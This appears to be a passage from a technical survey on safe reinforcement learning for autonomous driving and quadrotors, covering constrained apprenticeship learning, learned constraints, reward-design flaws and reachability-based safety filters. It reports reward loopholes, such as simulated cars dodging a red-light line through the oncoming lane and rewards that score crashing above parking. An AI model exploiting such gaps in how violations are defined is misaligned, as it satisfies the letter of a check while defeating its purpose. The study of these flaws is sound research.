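A learner that perfectly imitates a reckless driver will also drive recklessly, as the nasty styles show. But imitating a careful expert does not guarantee careful driving. The nice expert never crashed, while its imitator spent about 0.01% of its time in collision, or one step every 17 minutes at ten steps a second. This barely affects the computed distance between the two drivers, because squaring the gaps makes the 4-point difference in left-lane use count over 100,000 times as much as the difference in collisions.

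Demonstrations also tend to leave out failures, because people don't want to crash a car to provide an example. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) shows how much this can matter on an 8 × 8 grid, where an agent has to reach the opposite corner and moves at random 20% of the time. The expert had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. The learner received 10,000 of the expert's runs, none of which touched an unsafe cell, so they cannot have been a random sample. The algorithm inferred from these runs that the goal was valuable, but it treated the unsafe cells like any other empty cell. The learned policy had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps.

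### Checking every policy against a limit

Zhou and Li add a safety requirement written in probabilistic computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about how likely events are. On the grid, the requirement is that the probability of reaching an unsafe cell within 64 steps is at most p\*. A program called a probabilistic model checker computes this probability from the transition probabilities, without having to observe accidents.

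If a policy fails the check, another program produces a counterexample, a set of possible runs that all end in an unsafe state and whose probabilities add up to more than p\*. These runs serve as the bad examples missing from the expert's demonstrations. The learner computes their feature expectations and looks for reward weights under which the expert scores well above the safe policies found so far, and those policies score well above the counterexamples. An imitation weight between 0 and 1 balances these two aims.

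The search begins with a policy known to be safe, such as staying in the first cell, and an imitation weight of 1. A weight of 1 gives Abbeel and Ng's original algorithm. After each unsafe policy, the weight moves halfway towards a floor that starts at 0. After each safe policy, the floor rises to the weight that produced it, and the weight returns to 1. The search ends when a safe policy is close enough to the expert or the weight has almost reached the floor. It then returns the safe policy closest to the expert.

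The algorithm guarantees that the resulting policy meets the requirement and is at least as close to the expert as the initial policy. But it may return the initial policy itself, which could keep the car in the garage. The guarantee also depends on an accurate model, and in two of the three experiments Zhou and Li had to build the model from sampled data.

On the grid, the algorithm reduced the risk to 19.0% for a limit of 20% and to 4.2% for a limit of 5%, far below the expert's risk. The other experiments used two standard test problems, each with 2,000 safe demonstrations. In cart-pole, a cart balances a pole for up to 200 steps, and it is unsafe for the pole to lean more than 20 degrees while the cart is too far to the same side. In mountain car, a weak car has to get out of a valley within 66 steps by rocking back and forth, and has to obey speed limits near the two summits.

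| Limit on the risk | Cart-pole: risk | Cart-pole: steps upright | Mountain car: risk | Mountain car: steps to the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 49.1% | 165 | 69.2% | 54 |
| 60% | – | – | 43.4% | 57 |
| 50% | – | – | 47.2% | 55 |
| 40% | – | – | 29.3% | 61 |
| 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 18.9% | 64 |
| 25% | 9.3% | 136 | – | – |
| 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 4.9% | never arrived |
| 15% | 6.9% | 118 | – | – |
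| 10% | 7.2% | 136 | – | – |
| 5% | 0.04% | 83 | – | – |
| Safest possible policy | 0.0% | 8 | 0.0% | never arrived |

Imitation alone was again unsafe, even with flawless demonstrations. The search always found policies that met the limits, but it did not find the best safe policies. In cart-pole, the policy for the 10% limit would also have satisfied the 30% limit, and it kept the pole up for 136 steps, compared with 121 for the policy chosen for that limit. The test problems were also small. The largest grid on which Zhou and Li timed their program had 4,096 states, far fewer than a real road has.

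Ying and colleagues cite this work for their version of safe apprenticeship learning, which limits expected cumulative cost instead of the probability of entering danger. The two limits can give different results. Without discounting, one dangerous step on every trip has the same expected cost as ten dangerous steps on every tenth trip, but the chance of entering danger is 100% in the first case and 10% in the second. Zhou and Li's limit can also be written as an expected cost if the state records the time and whether the car has already been in danger, so that only the first entry counts. Their limit is therefore linear too, but it requires a larger model.

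If the expert is safe and λₑ is known exactly, the solution to Ying and colleagues' problem is to copy the expert, and the limit has no effect. The limit matters when the expert is reckless or the demonstrations are misleading, as the 10,000 successful runs were. Ying and colleagues present the problem as an example for their primal-dual method but do not test the method on it. Their experiment instead has an agent maximise a reward while staying close to a demonstration. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the framework to networks of agents, each with its own limit, and mentions connected cars at an intersection as one application.

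### Learning the limits as well

All of this assumes that someone can write down what counts as unsafe. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example of why this is difficult. The gap between cars during a highway merge has to be larger in bad weather when traffic is fast and sparse. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers such limits from expert demonstrations. If a shortcut would earn more reward and the expert never takes it, there is probably a rule against it. The method finds the best policy under the limits inferred so far, forbids what this policy does that the expert avoids, and repeats until the policy behaves like the expert.

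This reasoning usually requires a known reward, so the objective is again an ordinary cumulative reward and only the limits come from the expert. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removes that requirement. The demonstrators may have different destinations and preferences, as long as they all obey the same limits on expected cost and each cost is a weighted sum of known features. Any weighted average of safe drivers' feature expectations then also satisfies the limits. The paper's method, CoCoRL, uses the set of all such averages as its safe set and looks for the policy in it that earns the most reward on a new task.

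Suppose one safe driver speeds 10% of the time and never tailgates, while another tailgates 8% of the time and never speeds. A driver halfway between them, who speeds 5% of the time and tailgates 4%, must also be safe. A driver who speeds 10% of the time and tailgates 8% might not be, so CoCoRL excludes that behavior. It also excludes a driver who never does either, because nothing in the data shows that speeding and tailgating are the harmful features. Lindner and colleagues prove that no set larger than the one CoCoRL allows can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. This set has flat faces, so its limits are linear in λ and an ordinary constrained MDP can handle them.

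They also prove that a learned reward cannot always replace learned limits, again because the best policy under limits may have to be random.

CoCoRL was tested at a four-way intersection in a driving simulator, with synthetic demonstrators. With about 200 demonstrations it received high rewards, and every policy it found in the safe set was safe. Sometimes the search found no such policy, and the car then stopped before the intersection and received no reward. Cars that learned a reward instead mostly avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to others. An idealised imitator, which copied the demonstrators perfectly, did better than CoCoRL on familiar tasks. It did much worse when the demonstrations showed only turns and the car had to go straight, and it became unsafe when the surrounding drivers changed from defensive to aggressive. CoCoRL remained safe in both tests.

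Recent work has mostly tried to learn constraints from less information. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe demonstrations. Its method learns a model of how the robot moves, simulates small departures from the expert's actions, and marks those that would have earned more reward as probably forbidden. On five simulated robots, this reduced violations by 34.6% to 96.8% compared with an earlier method that also had 200,000 steps of possibly unsafe data. The inference is sound if the expert is optimal and the model is exact, but the model is least reliable away from the demonstrations, where the method needs it. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) also assumes known rewards, and scores each action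 by its expected reward and safety together. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses start and goal points so that the next demonstration reveals as much as possible about the limits. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) learns from people's preferences, which mix task and safety in unknown proportions, instead of treating the two separately.

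Applying a limit learned from one vehicle to another can be dangerous. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that inverse constraint learning recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, rather than the failures themselves. A safe driver never hits a tree, but also never approaches one too fast to stop, and the demonstrations cannot show which of the two the driver was avoiding. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop, and a truck that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50. If neither can swerve, the car can still stop when it is 30 metres from the tree, but a truck using the car's limits would crash. CoCoRL's limits avoid this problem because they apply to feature totals and hold for any vehicle with the same features and cost limits, but they only limit averages.

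*DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on drone footage of real traffic. The model scores each change in a car's position and speed by how unusual it would be for a human driver. A planner then keeps the score below a threshold at every step, along with fixed limits such as a 10-metre gap to the car in front. The planned drives never broke the learned rule, and 86% were successful. The planner enforces the same rule that the researchers used to count violations, so the lack of violations shows that the planner works, but not that the rule captures what makes human driving safe.

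## Hand-written reward functions for driving

Apprenticeship learning takes its objective from an expert. Many researchers who apply reinforcement learning to driving instead write the reward by hand, usually as a weighted sum of terms for speed, progress, collisions and lane position. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked how well such sums reflect what people want from a driver. They reviewed 19 papers, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run, so they had to ask the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details.

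### Eight checks on a reward function

The first of the eight checks is for reward shaping, which means rewarding the agent for behaviour that usually accompanies good driving instead of for good outcomes. At least 13 of the 19 papers did this. Several penalised distance from the centre of the lane, and one penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. The second and third checks compare the reward function's ranking of journeys with people's ranking, first when outcomes are certain and then when they depend on chance. The fourth is for loopholes, such as driving in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly.

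Failing any of the other four is only a warning. The reward may leave out something important, such as the passengers' comfort, or count the same harm twice, for example by penalising both collisions and repair costs. The paper may not describe the task fully, or the designers may have tuned the reward by watching what the agent learned. All eight teams that described their design process had done this. A reward tuned this way may suit one algorithm and a short training run but work badly elsewhere.

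### Crashing halfway or staying parked

For the second check, Knox and colleagues imagine a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and another that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, so a sound reward function should give it the higher total. They could calculate both totals for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of those nine, the crash scored higher. One of the seven came from a racing game, which they exempt from real-world safety standards.

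The table shows five of the nine, with the totals that Knox and colleagues calculated.

| What the reward mainly pays for | Penalty for a crash | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Speed in city traffic | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Speed at a roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Closeness to a desired speed | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
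| Getting through an intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The first row comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The car gains 1 point per metre and 3 points for picking up speed. It loses 2 points for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for being wrecked. In the second row, the penalty of 100 equals the reward for about 0.17 seconds of driving at 60 km/h.

All five rewards rank arrival highest, and a crash ends the run and loses the points for the rest of the route, so the agent still has a reason to avoid crashing. The check reveals a problem when the car cannot drive safely enough. In thick fog, for example, an agent with one of the first four rewards would set off, whereas a sensible person would stay at home.

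### How many crashes a reward tolerates

The two rewards that passed the second check still had to pass the third, which asks how often a car may crash before staying parked scores better. Let p be the share of trips that succeed, with the rest ending in a crash halfway. The break-even value of p solves

G(parked) = p G(arrival) + (1 − p) G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a journey, without discounting.

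The last row of the table comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues about turning at intersections. The car receives −0.01 for each 0.2-second time step, −10 for a crash and +1 for getting through. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful turn takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and covers 20 metres. The total reward for that turn is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway through, after 10 steps, gives a total of −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. A car that never moves runs out of time after 20 seconds, or 100 steps, with a total of −1.

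Compared with staying parked, each success therefore gains 1.8 points and each crash loses 9.1. It takes 9.1/1.8 ≈ 5.06 successes to make up for one crash, a success rate of p = 0.835. Counting the half-trip that ends in the crash, the car covers 5.56 trips of 20 metres per crash, so it scores better than a parked car if it crashes less than once every 111 metres or so.

Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often drunk Americans aged 16 or 17 crash. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would score driving higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often.

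These figures are rough, because Knox and colleagues had to assume many of the distances and speeds, and they compare one turn at an intersection, where crashes are common, with a person's average over all roads. They also leave out the discounting that nearly all the papers used in training. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the break-even distance in the example rises from 111 metres to about 145. But errors of this size hardly matter when the shortfall is a factor of thousands.

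### A wrong number or a missing limit

Part of the problem is that the penalties are too small. In the intersection example, a penalty of C gives a break-even rate of one crash every C/1.8 trips. The estimate for the drunk teenager is roughly 2,000 km per crash, or 100,000 trips of 20 metres, so the penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10 to break even at that rate. This changes only the size of the penalty, so the reward is still an ordinary cumulative one.

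A larger penalty does not solve everything, because the crash rate it allows depends on the rest of the task. Isele and colleagues also trained cars at intersections with a blocked view, where the time limit was 60 seconds instead of 20, so a car that stays parked loses 3 points instead of 1. If a successful turn still takes 4 seconds, the same penalty of 10 now allows a crash every 47 metres, although nobody decided that crashes matter less when the view is blocked. A constrained MDP would let the designer state the permitted crash rate directly and leave the algorithm to find the penalty. A well-chosen penalty may work as well in any one setting, but the designer has to find it again whenever the setting changes.

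A penalty's effect also depends on how well the car already drives. With a penalty of 180,000, a car that still crashes on one trip in ten would correctly learn to stay parked, and would get no more practice. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this objection and suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. A primal-dual method also changes the penalty during training, but it keeps adjusting until the car meets the limit, whereas Knox and colleagues' schedule stops at a value the designer chose in advance.

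They also suggest expressing every term in money, as the New York tax system did. Designers could then base the penalty for a fatal crash on a figure from outside the training process, such as the $11.6 million at which the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life in 2020. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that driving researchers paid too little attention to designing the reward.

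### Imitation with a safety reward

Waymo, the robotaxi company, avoided much of the design problem by combining a simple reward with imitation. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. The reward only penalises getting within a metre of another object or of the road's edge. On its own, it would give a car little reason to go anywhere. The wish to make progress, along with most traffic rules, has to come from the human data. The full objective is

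V(π) + β E[ log π(a|s) ]

where V(π) is the cumulative reward and the average runs over the human drivers' states and actions. The second term is higher when the policy gives a high probability to what the human did, and β sets its weight.

The first term is linear in the occupancy measure λ, but the second is not, because π(a|s) is one entry of λ divided by a sum of entries. The second term is also not concave in general, so neither cumulative reward nor the framework of Ying and colleagues covers it.

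Lu and colleagues tested four methods on ten-second stretches of recorded traffic. A failure is any collision or departure from the road. The figures below are for policies trained on the hardest 10% of the data.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenarios | Failures, all scenarios | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the human's actions | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
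| Matching the human's occupancy measure | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Safety reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Safety reward and copying | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The combined policy failed 38% less often than the better imitator in the hardest scenarios, but over all scenarios it did slightly worse and covered less ground. The imitator had no explicit penalty for collisions, and in a sample of failures it clipped objects 16 times, against 8 for the combined policy. Other cars hit the combined policy more often, but some of those collisions may be artefacts of the test, because the recorded traffic could not react to it.

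These results support part of the case against cumulative reward, because a nonlinear imitation term clearly helped. The safety term was still a fixed penalty, and Lu and colleagues suggest an explicit safety constraint for future work.

### A simple reward with ordered penalties

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, went back to pure reinforcement learning with a much simpler reward. They had found that Roach, a popular driving agent with a heavily shaped reward, sometimes learned to wait at green lights. Its reward paid it for standing still at a red light, so it waited for the next one. Their own agent, CaRL, earns points only for completing the route, up to 100 in total. The reward at each step is

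r = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × (penalty factors) − T

The penalty factors lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the reward while the car breaks a lesser rule, such as the speed limit. A serious infraction ends the run, and T subtracts one further point for a collision or running a red light. This ranks the rules, so the car should normally keep to the speed limit but may break it to avoid a collision. Despite the multiplication, this is still an ordinary cumulative reward, provided the state records everything the penalties depend on.

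CaRL's reward fails Knox and colleagues' second check because a crash halfway along the route scores 50 − 1 = 49, while staying parked scores 0. Driving scores better than parking even if every trip ends in a crash, as long as the car completes more than 1% of the route. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the crash penalty T small so that an agent early in training would not learn to stay put.

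Yet CaRL drives far better than earlier agents. It scored 64 on a set of difficult CARLA routes, compared with 22 for Roach, and had 85% fewer collisions with vehicles and 98% fewer with pedestrians. The parking test is therefore a poor guide to how often a trained car will crash. It tests the decision to drive at all, which CaRL is designed to leave to others.

Planners that follow hand-written rules still scored higher than CaRL. One scored 73 on the same routes, although it had advance information about the type of hazard ahead, which no real car would have. On nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, another had a collision score of 98.1 out of 100 when the surrounding traffic did not react, compared with 97.4 for CaRL.

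### Self-play on a large scale

The strongest evidence that a plain weighted sum can be enough comes from *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, an Apple paper by Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025). They trained one neural network to control all the cars, cyclists and pedestrians, up to 150 per map, in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. The network learned from 1.6 billion km of simulated driving and no human data. Its reward adds up terms for reaching goals, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying signals and driving smoothly.

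The policy beat the best previous systems on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax (a simulator based on Waymo's recordings). Each of those systems specialised in one of the three. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five of them. In a longer test among copies of itself, it averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, and in San Francisco the figure may be as low as 24,800 km per crash of any kind. The comparison favours the simulated cars, because every other driver was using the same policy with its settings adjusted towards safety. The policy also received the positions of nearby cars directly instead of inferring them from camera images.

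GIGAFLOW gives each simulated driver its own random reward weights and lets the driver observe them, so the network learns driving styles that range from cautious to willing to run red lights. An operator can then make the car more law-abiding by raising the weight on red lights, without retraining it. This eases the problem of choosing a penalty in advance. The operator can measure violations at several settings and pick one that meets the limit, which amounts to searching for a Lagrange multiplier by hand.

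### Loopholes in the definition of a violation

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried a similar method on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use it on real roads. Their better model collided in 2.20% of Waymax scenarios, compared with 0.43% for GIGAFLOW, and they consider their collision rates too high for real traffic. Scale may explain much of the gap, since their network was a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and this model trained on 57 years of simulated driving instead of 9,500.

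Some failures came from the reward itself. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the intersection and penalised any car that touched it. Some cars avoided the line by driving around it through the oncoming lane, which accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. Most of the other violations arose because CARLA and their own simulator defined running a red light differently.

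Neither a heavier penalty nor a constraint would have closed this loophole. A constrained MDP that allowed no red-light violations would still have defined a violation as touching the line, so the detour would have satisfied it. Sisask and colleagues propose to correct the definition by penalising driving through the intersection while the light is red. They have no definition for other rules. For example, they have not found a general way to determine whether a car has yielded at a stop line, which both a reward and a constraint would need. In 63 tests where two cars approached an intersection, the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road 59% of the time.

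They also tested how much the weights matter. Cars left the road more often when the penalty for doing so was very low, but raising the penalty above a quarter of its maximum made no difference. The remaining departures probably reflect a lack of skill, which a higher penalty cannot correct.

### Adding human data again

Self-play can produce cars that drive well with each other but surprise people. *SPACeR* (2025) therefore adds a reward for human-like driving, based on a model trained on recorded traffic. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that 30 minutes of human demonstrations cut the rate of at-fault collisions from 28.9% to 16.8% when the cars trained on 100 maps. Three hours of demonstrations lowered it only to 21.8%. Training on 10,000 maps with no human data had a much larger effect, lowering the rate to 3.2%.

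*CorrectionPlanner* (2026) starts from a policy that imitates human drivers and penalises large departures from it during reinforcement learning. The reward is −1 if the car crashes and otherwise the share of the human driver's progress that it achieves. This passes the second of Knox and colleagues' checks, since a crash scores −1 and a parked car 0. But a full trip scores only 1, so a car that crashed on every second trip and completed the rest would average 0, the same as a parked car. The design also relies on a separate network that estimates the collision risk of each proposed movement, so that the planner can correct a dangerous one before making it.

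### California's freeway ban

Real cars also have to satisfy regulators, who may not judge them by averages. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Another car had tried to pass a police vehicle holding back traffic. Six days before the order, three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all five areas of the country where it offered them.

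By Waymo's own analyses, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do. But a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anyone does not worsen that record. The regulator treated entering a closed road as a violation in itself and imposed a hard constraint, barring the cars from California freeways. These events do not show how Waymo trained the cars, or whether a different objective would have kept them out of the closure.

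## A quadrotor that must not crash while it learns

California imposed its hard constraint on cars that Waymo had already trained, but engineers can also build one into the controls so that it holds while the system is learning. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) take this approach in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, which Ying and colleagues cite for autonomous driving. The paper describes a supervisory program that works with any learning algorithm and overrides it only when necessary. The experiments use quadrotors (small helicopters with four rotors) rather than cars. The quadrotors learn to fly up and down in a laboratory without hitting the floor or the ceiling.

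### States from which a crash is avoidable

A rule such as "never touch the wall" defines a set of permitted states. The safe set contains only the permitted states from which the controller can keep to the rule forever. It leaves out states where the car is already going too fast to stop in time, as in Qadri and colleagues' example of the tree.

Suppose a car heading straight for a wall brakes at 8 m/s², but slopes and wet patches can raise or lower this deceleration by up to 2 m/s². The controller can then rely on only 6 m/s² of braking, so stopping from speed v takes up to v²/12 metres. The table shows how this distance depends on the assumed disturbance.

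| Speed | No disturbance | Up to 2 m/s² | Up to 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s | 2.3 m | 3 m | 4.5 m |
| 12 m/s | 9 m | 12 m | 18 m |
| 18 m/s | 20.3 m | 27 m | 40.5 m |
| 24 m/s | 36 m | 48 m | 72 m |

With a bound of 2 m/s², a car travelling at 12 m/s is in the safe set if it is at least 12 metres from the wall. At 30 metres, a learning algorithm may take any action, including accelerating. At the edge of the safe set, the supervisor has to brake fully. Engineers calculate this edge in advance from a model of the vehicle instead of inferring it from demonstrations.

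### A game between controller and disturbance

Braking in a straight line has a simple formula, but most vehicles do not. Fisac and colleagues use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a general method for computing safe sets, named after the type of differential equation it solves. Their quadrotor has a two-part state x, its height and its vertical speed. The model is

acceleration = k u + k₀ − 9.8 + d(x)

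where u is the motor thrust, from 0 to 1, and k and k₀ are constants that they measured by running the motors with the vehicle on a scale. The last term, d(x), is the disturbance. It covers everything the model leaves out, and they know only that it lies within some bound. The permitted states are those with a height between 0 and 2.8 metres.

Let l(x) be the distance from x to the nearest forbidden state, negative if x is itself forbidden. The method treats safety as a game in which the controller picks the thrust and an opponent picks the disturbance. The score is the smallest value of l over the whole future, which the controller tries to maximize and the opponent tries to minimize. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains that the opponent may take the controller's current choice into account. Although wind does not react to a pilot, one of the possible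 winds will happen to be the worst for whatever the pilot does.

The score under best play on both sides is the safety value V(x), and the safe set consists of the states where V(x) ≥ 0. In short time steps, V satisfies

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over d of V(x′) }

where x′ is the next state. A computer lays a grid over the states and starts with V = l, which considers only the present. Each time it applies the formula across the grid, it looks one step further ahead, and it stops when the values settle. In the braking example, V is the distance to the wall minus v²/12. At 30 metres and 12 m/s it is 18, so the car can be sure of stopping 18 metres short.

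V measures the worst moment of a run instead of adding up all the moments as a cumulative reward does, so many safe hours cannot make up for one crash in V.

The learning algorithm controls the vehicle while V(x) is above zero. Otherwise, the supervisor applies the action that raises V fastest under the worst disturbance. For a quadrotor falling towards the floor, that action is full thrust. If the disturbance stays within its bound at the edge of the safe set, the vehicle never leaves that set, whatever the learning algorithm does.

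### Checking the model in flight

A wide disturbance bound shrinks the safe set and leaves the quadrotor little room to practise, while a bound that is too tight invalidates the guarantee. Fisac and colleagues therefore estimate the disturbance from flight data. They subtract the model's predicted acceleration from the measured acceleration and fit a Gaussian process to the differences. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a best estimate and a standard deviation for every state. The standard deviation is small near states the quadrotor has visited and large elsewhere. The new bound at each state is the range that contains the disturbance with 95% probability. If the estimate is −0.3 m/s² and the standard deviation is 0.4 m/s², the bound runs from about −1.1 to 0.5 m/s².

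Recomputing the safe set can take seconds or minutes, and the old set may prove wrong in the meantime. The system therefore keeps updating the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within the bound used for the last computation. If new measurements move the estimate in the example from −0.3 to +0.3, with the same standard deviation, this probability drops from 95% to about 68%. The supervisor takes over when the probability falls below a threshold set by the designer, even if the quadrotor is in the middle of the safe set.

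This check covers only the current state, so it guarantees only that the safe action keeps V from falling at that moment, with at least the calculated probability. Fisac and colleagues also derive a stronger check, based on a proof that the vehicle stays safe if the bound is correct everywhere along at least one contour of V between the vehicle and the edge of the safe set. But the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at a time, too few to cover a contour well, so the researchers used the weaker check in flight.

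### Three flight experiments

In the first experiment, a quadrotor had to alternate between hovering at 1.5 metres and at 0.1 metres. The learning algorithm adjusted the weights that turn height and speed errors into thrust. All the weights started at zero and the quadrotor started in mid-air, so it went straight into free fall. At the edge of the safe set, the supervisor applied full thrust, and the quadrotor hovered near the floor for a while as control switched rapidly between the supervisor and the algorithm. After about 40 seconds it began to climb. It never crashed, and after 60 seconds it roughly followed the required path, with the supervisor overriding the algorithm only on the steep descents.

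The overrides also slowed training, because the algorithm learns from the results of its own commands and so learns little while another controller is flying.

That flight used a fixed disturbance bound of 1.5 m/s². In the second experiment, the system replaced this bound with one estimated from the first ten seconds of data, but the new bound was too optimistic. The measured disturbances kept approaching it, and the supervisor repeatedly steered the vehicle away from the floor. With 20 seconds of data, the system computed a third safe set, larger than the original and smaller than the faulty one, and the vehicle resumed its task.

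The third experiment used a lighter quadrotor with a bound of 2 m/s², which was ample for normal flight. After about 45 seconds, the researchers switched on a floor fan that blew across the vehicle's path, most strongly near the ground. With the in-flight check, the supervisor detected the mismatch and kept the quadrotor out of the airflow for the rest of the flight. Without the check, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly.

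The vehicle that crashed still had a safe set and a supervisor, but both relied on a bound that the fan had made wrong. The car in the braking example could likewise crash if its bound were wrong. If the supervisor waits to brake until the car is 12 metres from the wall at 12 m/s, and the road reduces braking by 4 m/s² instead of the assumed 2, the car hits the wall at about 7 m/s. Fisac and colleagues report only one flight with the check and one without it, which shows the mechanism working but not how often it would fail.

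### Forbidding crashes or limiting their average

A constrained MDP limits crashes only on average, so it would let the quadrotor crash occasionally, for example once per 1,000 flights. Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ = 0.99 per step, a crash at step 200 has a weight of 0.13, so the same limit would allow one such crash in about 134 flights. A limit on tail losses is stricter about rare disasters but still permits some. Crashes do no harm in simulation, but in a laboratory with one quadrotor, the first may end the experiment.

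The difference is larger during training. A primal-dual method typically learns about crashes by crashing, while Fisac and colleagues' supervisor gets this information from the model and uses it from the first second.

Their limit can still be written in terms of the occupancy measure. For any given disturbance, λ must be zero for every state outside the permitted range, just as New York's legal rules set some entries to zero. This constraint is linear, and a constrained MDP expresses it exactly with a cost of 1 for each forbidden state and a limit of zero. However, a constrained MDP leaves out the opponent, because it assumes known transition probabilities, whereas the quadrotor must cope with every disturbance within the bound. The flying task is also ordinary, since the algorithm reduces tracking errors over time. The paper is good evidence that learning machines need safety limits, but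 it contains no task that cumulative reward cannot express and no curved limits on λ that would require a convex constrained MDP.

Reachability and average constraints can also be used together. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a car to steer around a stationary obstacle on a slippery road. They estimated V from more than 300 emergency manoeuvres by professional drivers and assigned a cost of up to 1 to each step outside the estimated safe set. They limited the expected discounted cost to 1, which allowed the car about one early step per run well outside the set.

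In simulation, the trained policy avoided the obstacle and returned to its lane in all ten runs. A version whose cost depended only on the present state also avoided every collision, but it completed the manoeuvre in only seven runs. The look-ahead therefore improved the recovery after the swerve, but the test was too easy to show a difference in crashes. Jiang and colleagues then tried the policy on a real passenger car at about 15 m/s. The car's peak sideways speed was 0.67 m/s, compared with 1.24 m/s under a conventional planner and controller.

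### The cost of a guarantee

To compute a safe set, engineers need a model of how the vehicle moves, and the computation grows very quickly with the number of state variables. The quadrotor needed only two variables because a separate controller kept it level. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial that Fisac co-wrote, uses five for a simple model of a small car on a track: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. The grid has 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, about 159 million. A sixth variable with 50 values would raise the total to almost 8 billion. The tutorial puts the practical limit at about six variables on standard hardware.

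Engineers can sometimes split a system into smaller parts and calculate V exactly, as Bansal and colleagues describe for a ten-variable quadrotor model. More often, engineers train a neural network to approximate V, but the network's errors undermine the guarantee. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) used this kind of approximation for simulated robots with more than 40 observed variables. The approximate supervisors made violations during training much rarer but offered no formal guarantee.

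The guarantee is also probabilistic when the disturbance bound comes from data. Fisac and colleagues' 95% applies to each state separately, so the chance that the bound holds everywhere along the edge of the safe set is generally lower. A designer can require 99.9% instead, but then the safe set shrinks and may disappear.

### Safety filters on cars

Engineers now call this kind of supervisor a safety filter, and since 2025 several groups have applied learned versions to cars. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) compares a controller with and without a filter on a small F1Tenth-type race car, in 30 runs of up to 25 seconds. Without the filter, the car crashed every time, after 36 metres on average, while with it the car never crashed and covered 187 metres on average. Every run began inside the verified safe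 set, as the method requires.

Modelling a full-size car near the limit of its grip takes more variables. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) use eight, including sideslip and steering angle. Random training states include few close calls, so they generate some. They start with states in which the car just touches the edge of the track while moving parallel to it, then calculate backwards to find how it could have got there. Adding these near misses to the training data sped up learning and reduced failures. The filter takes about 3 milliseconds to run, and they tested it in a real car with a human driver.

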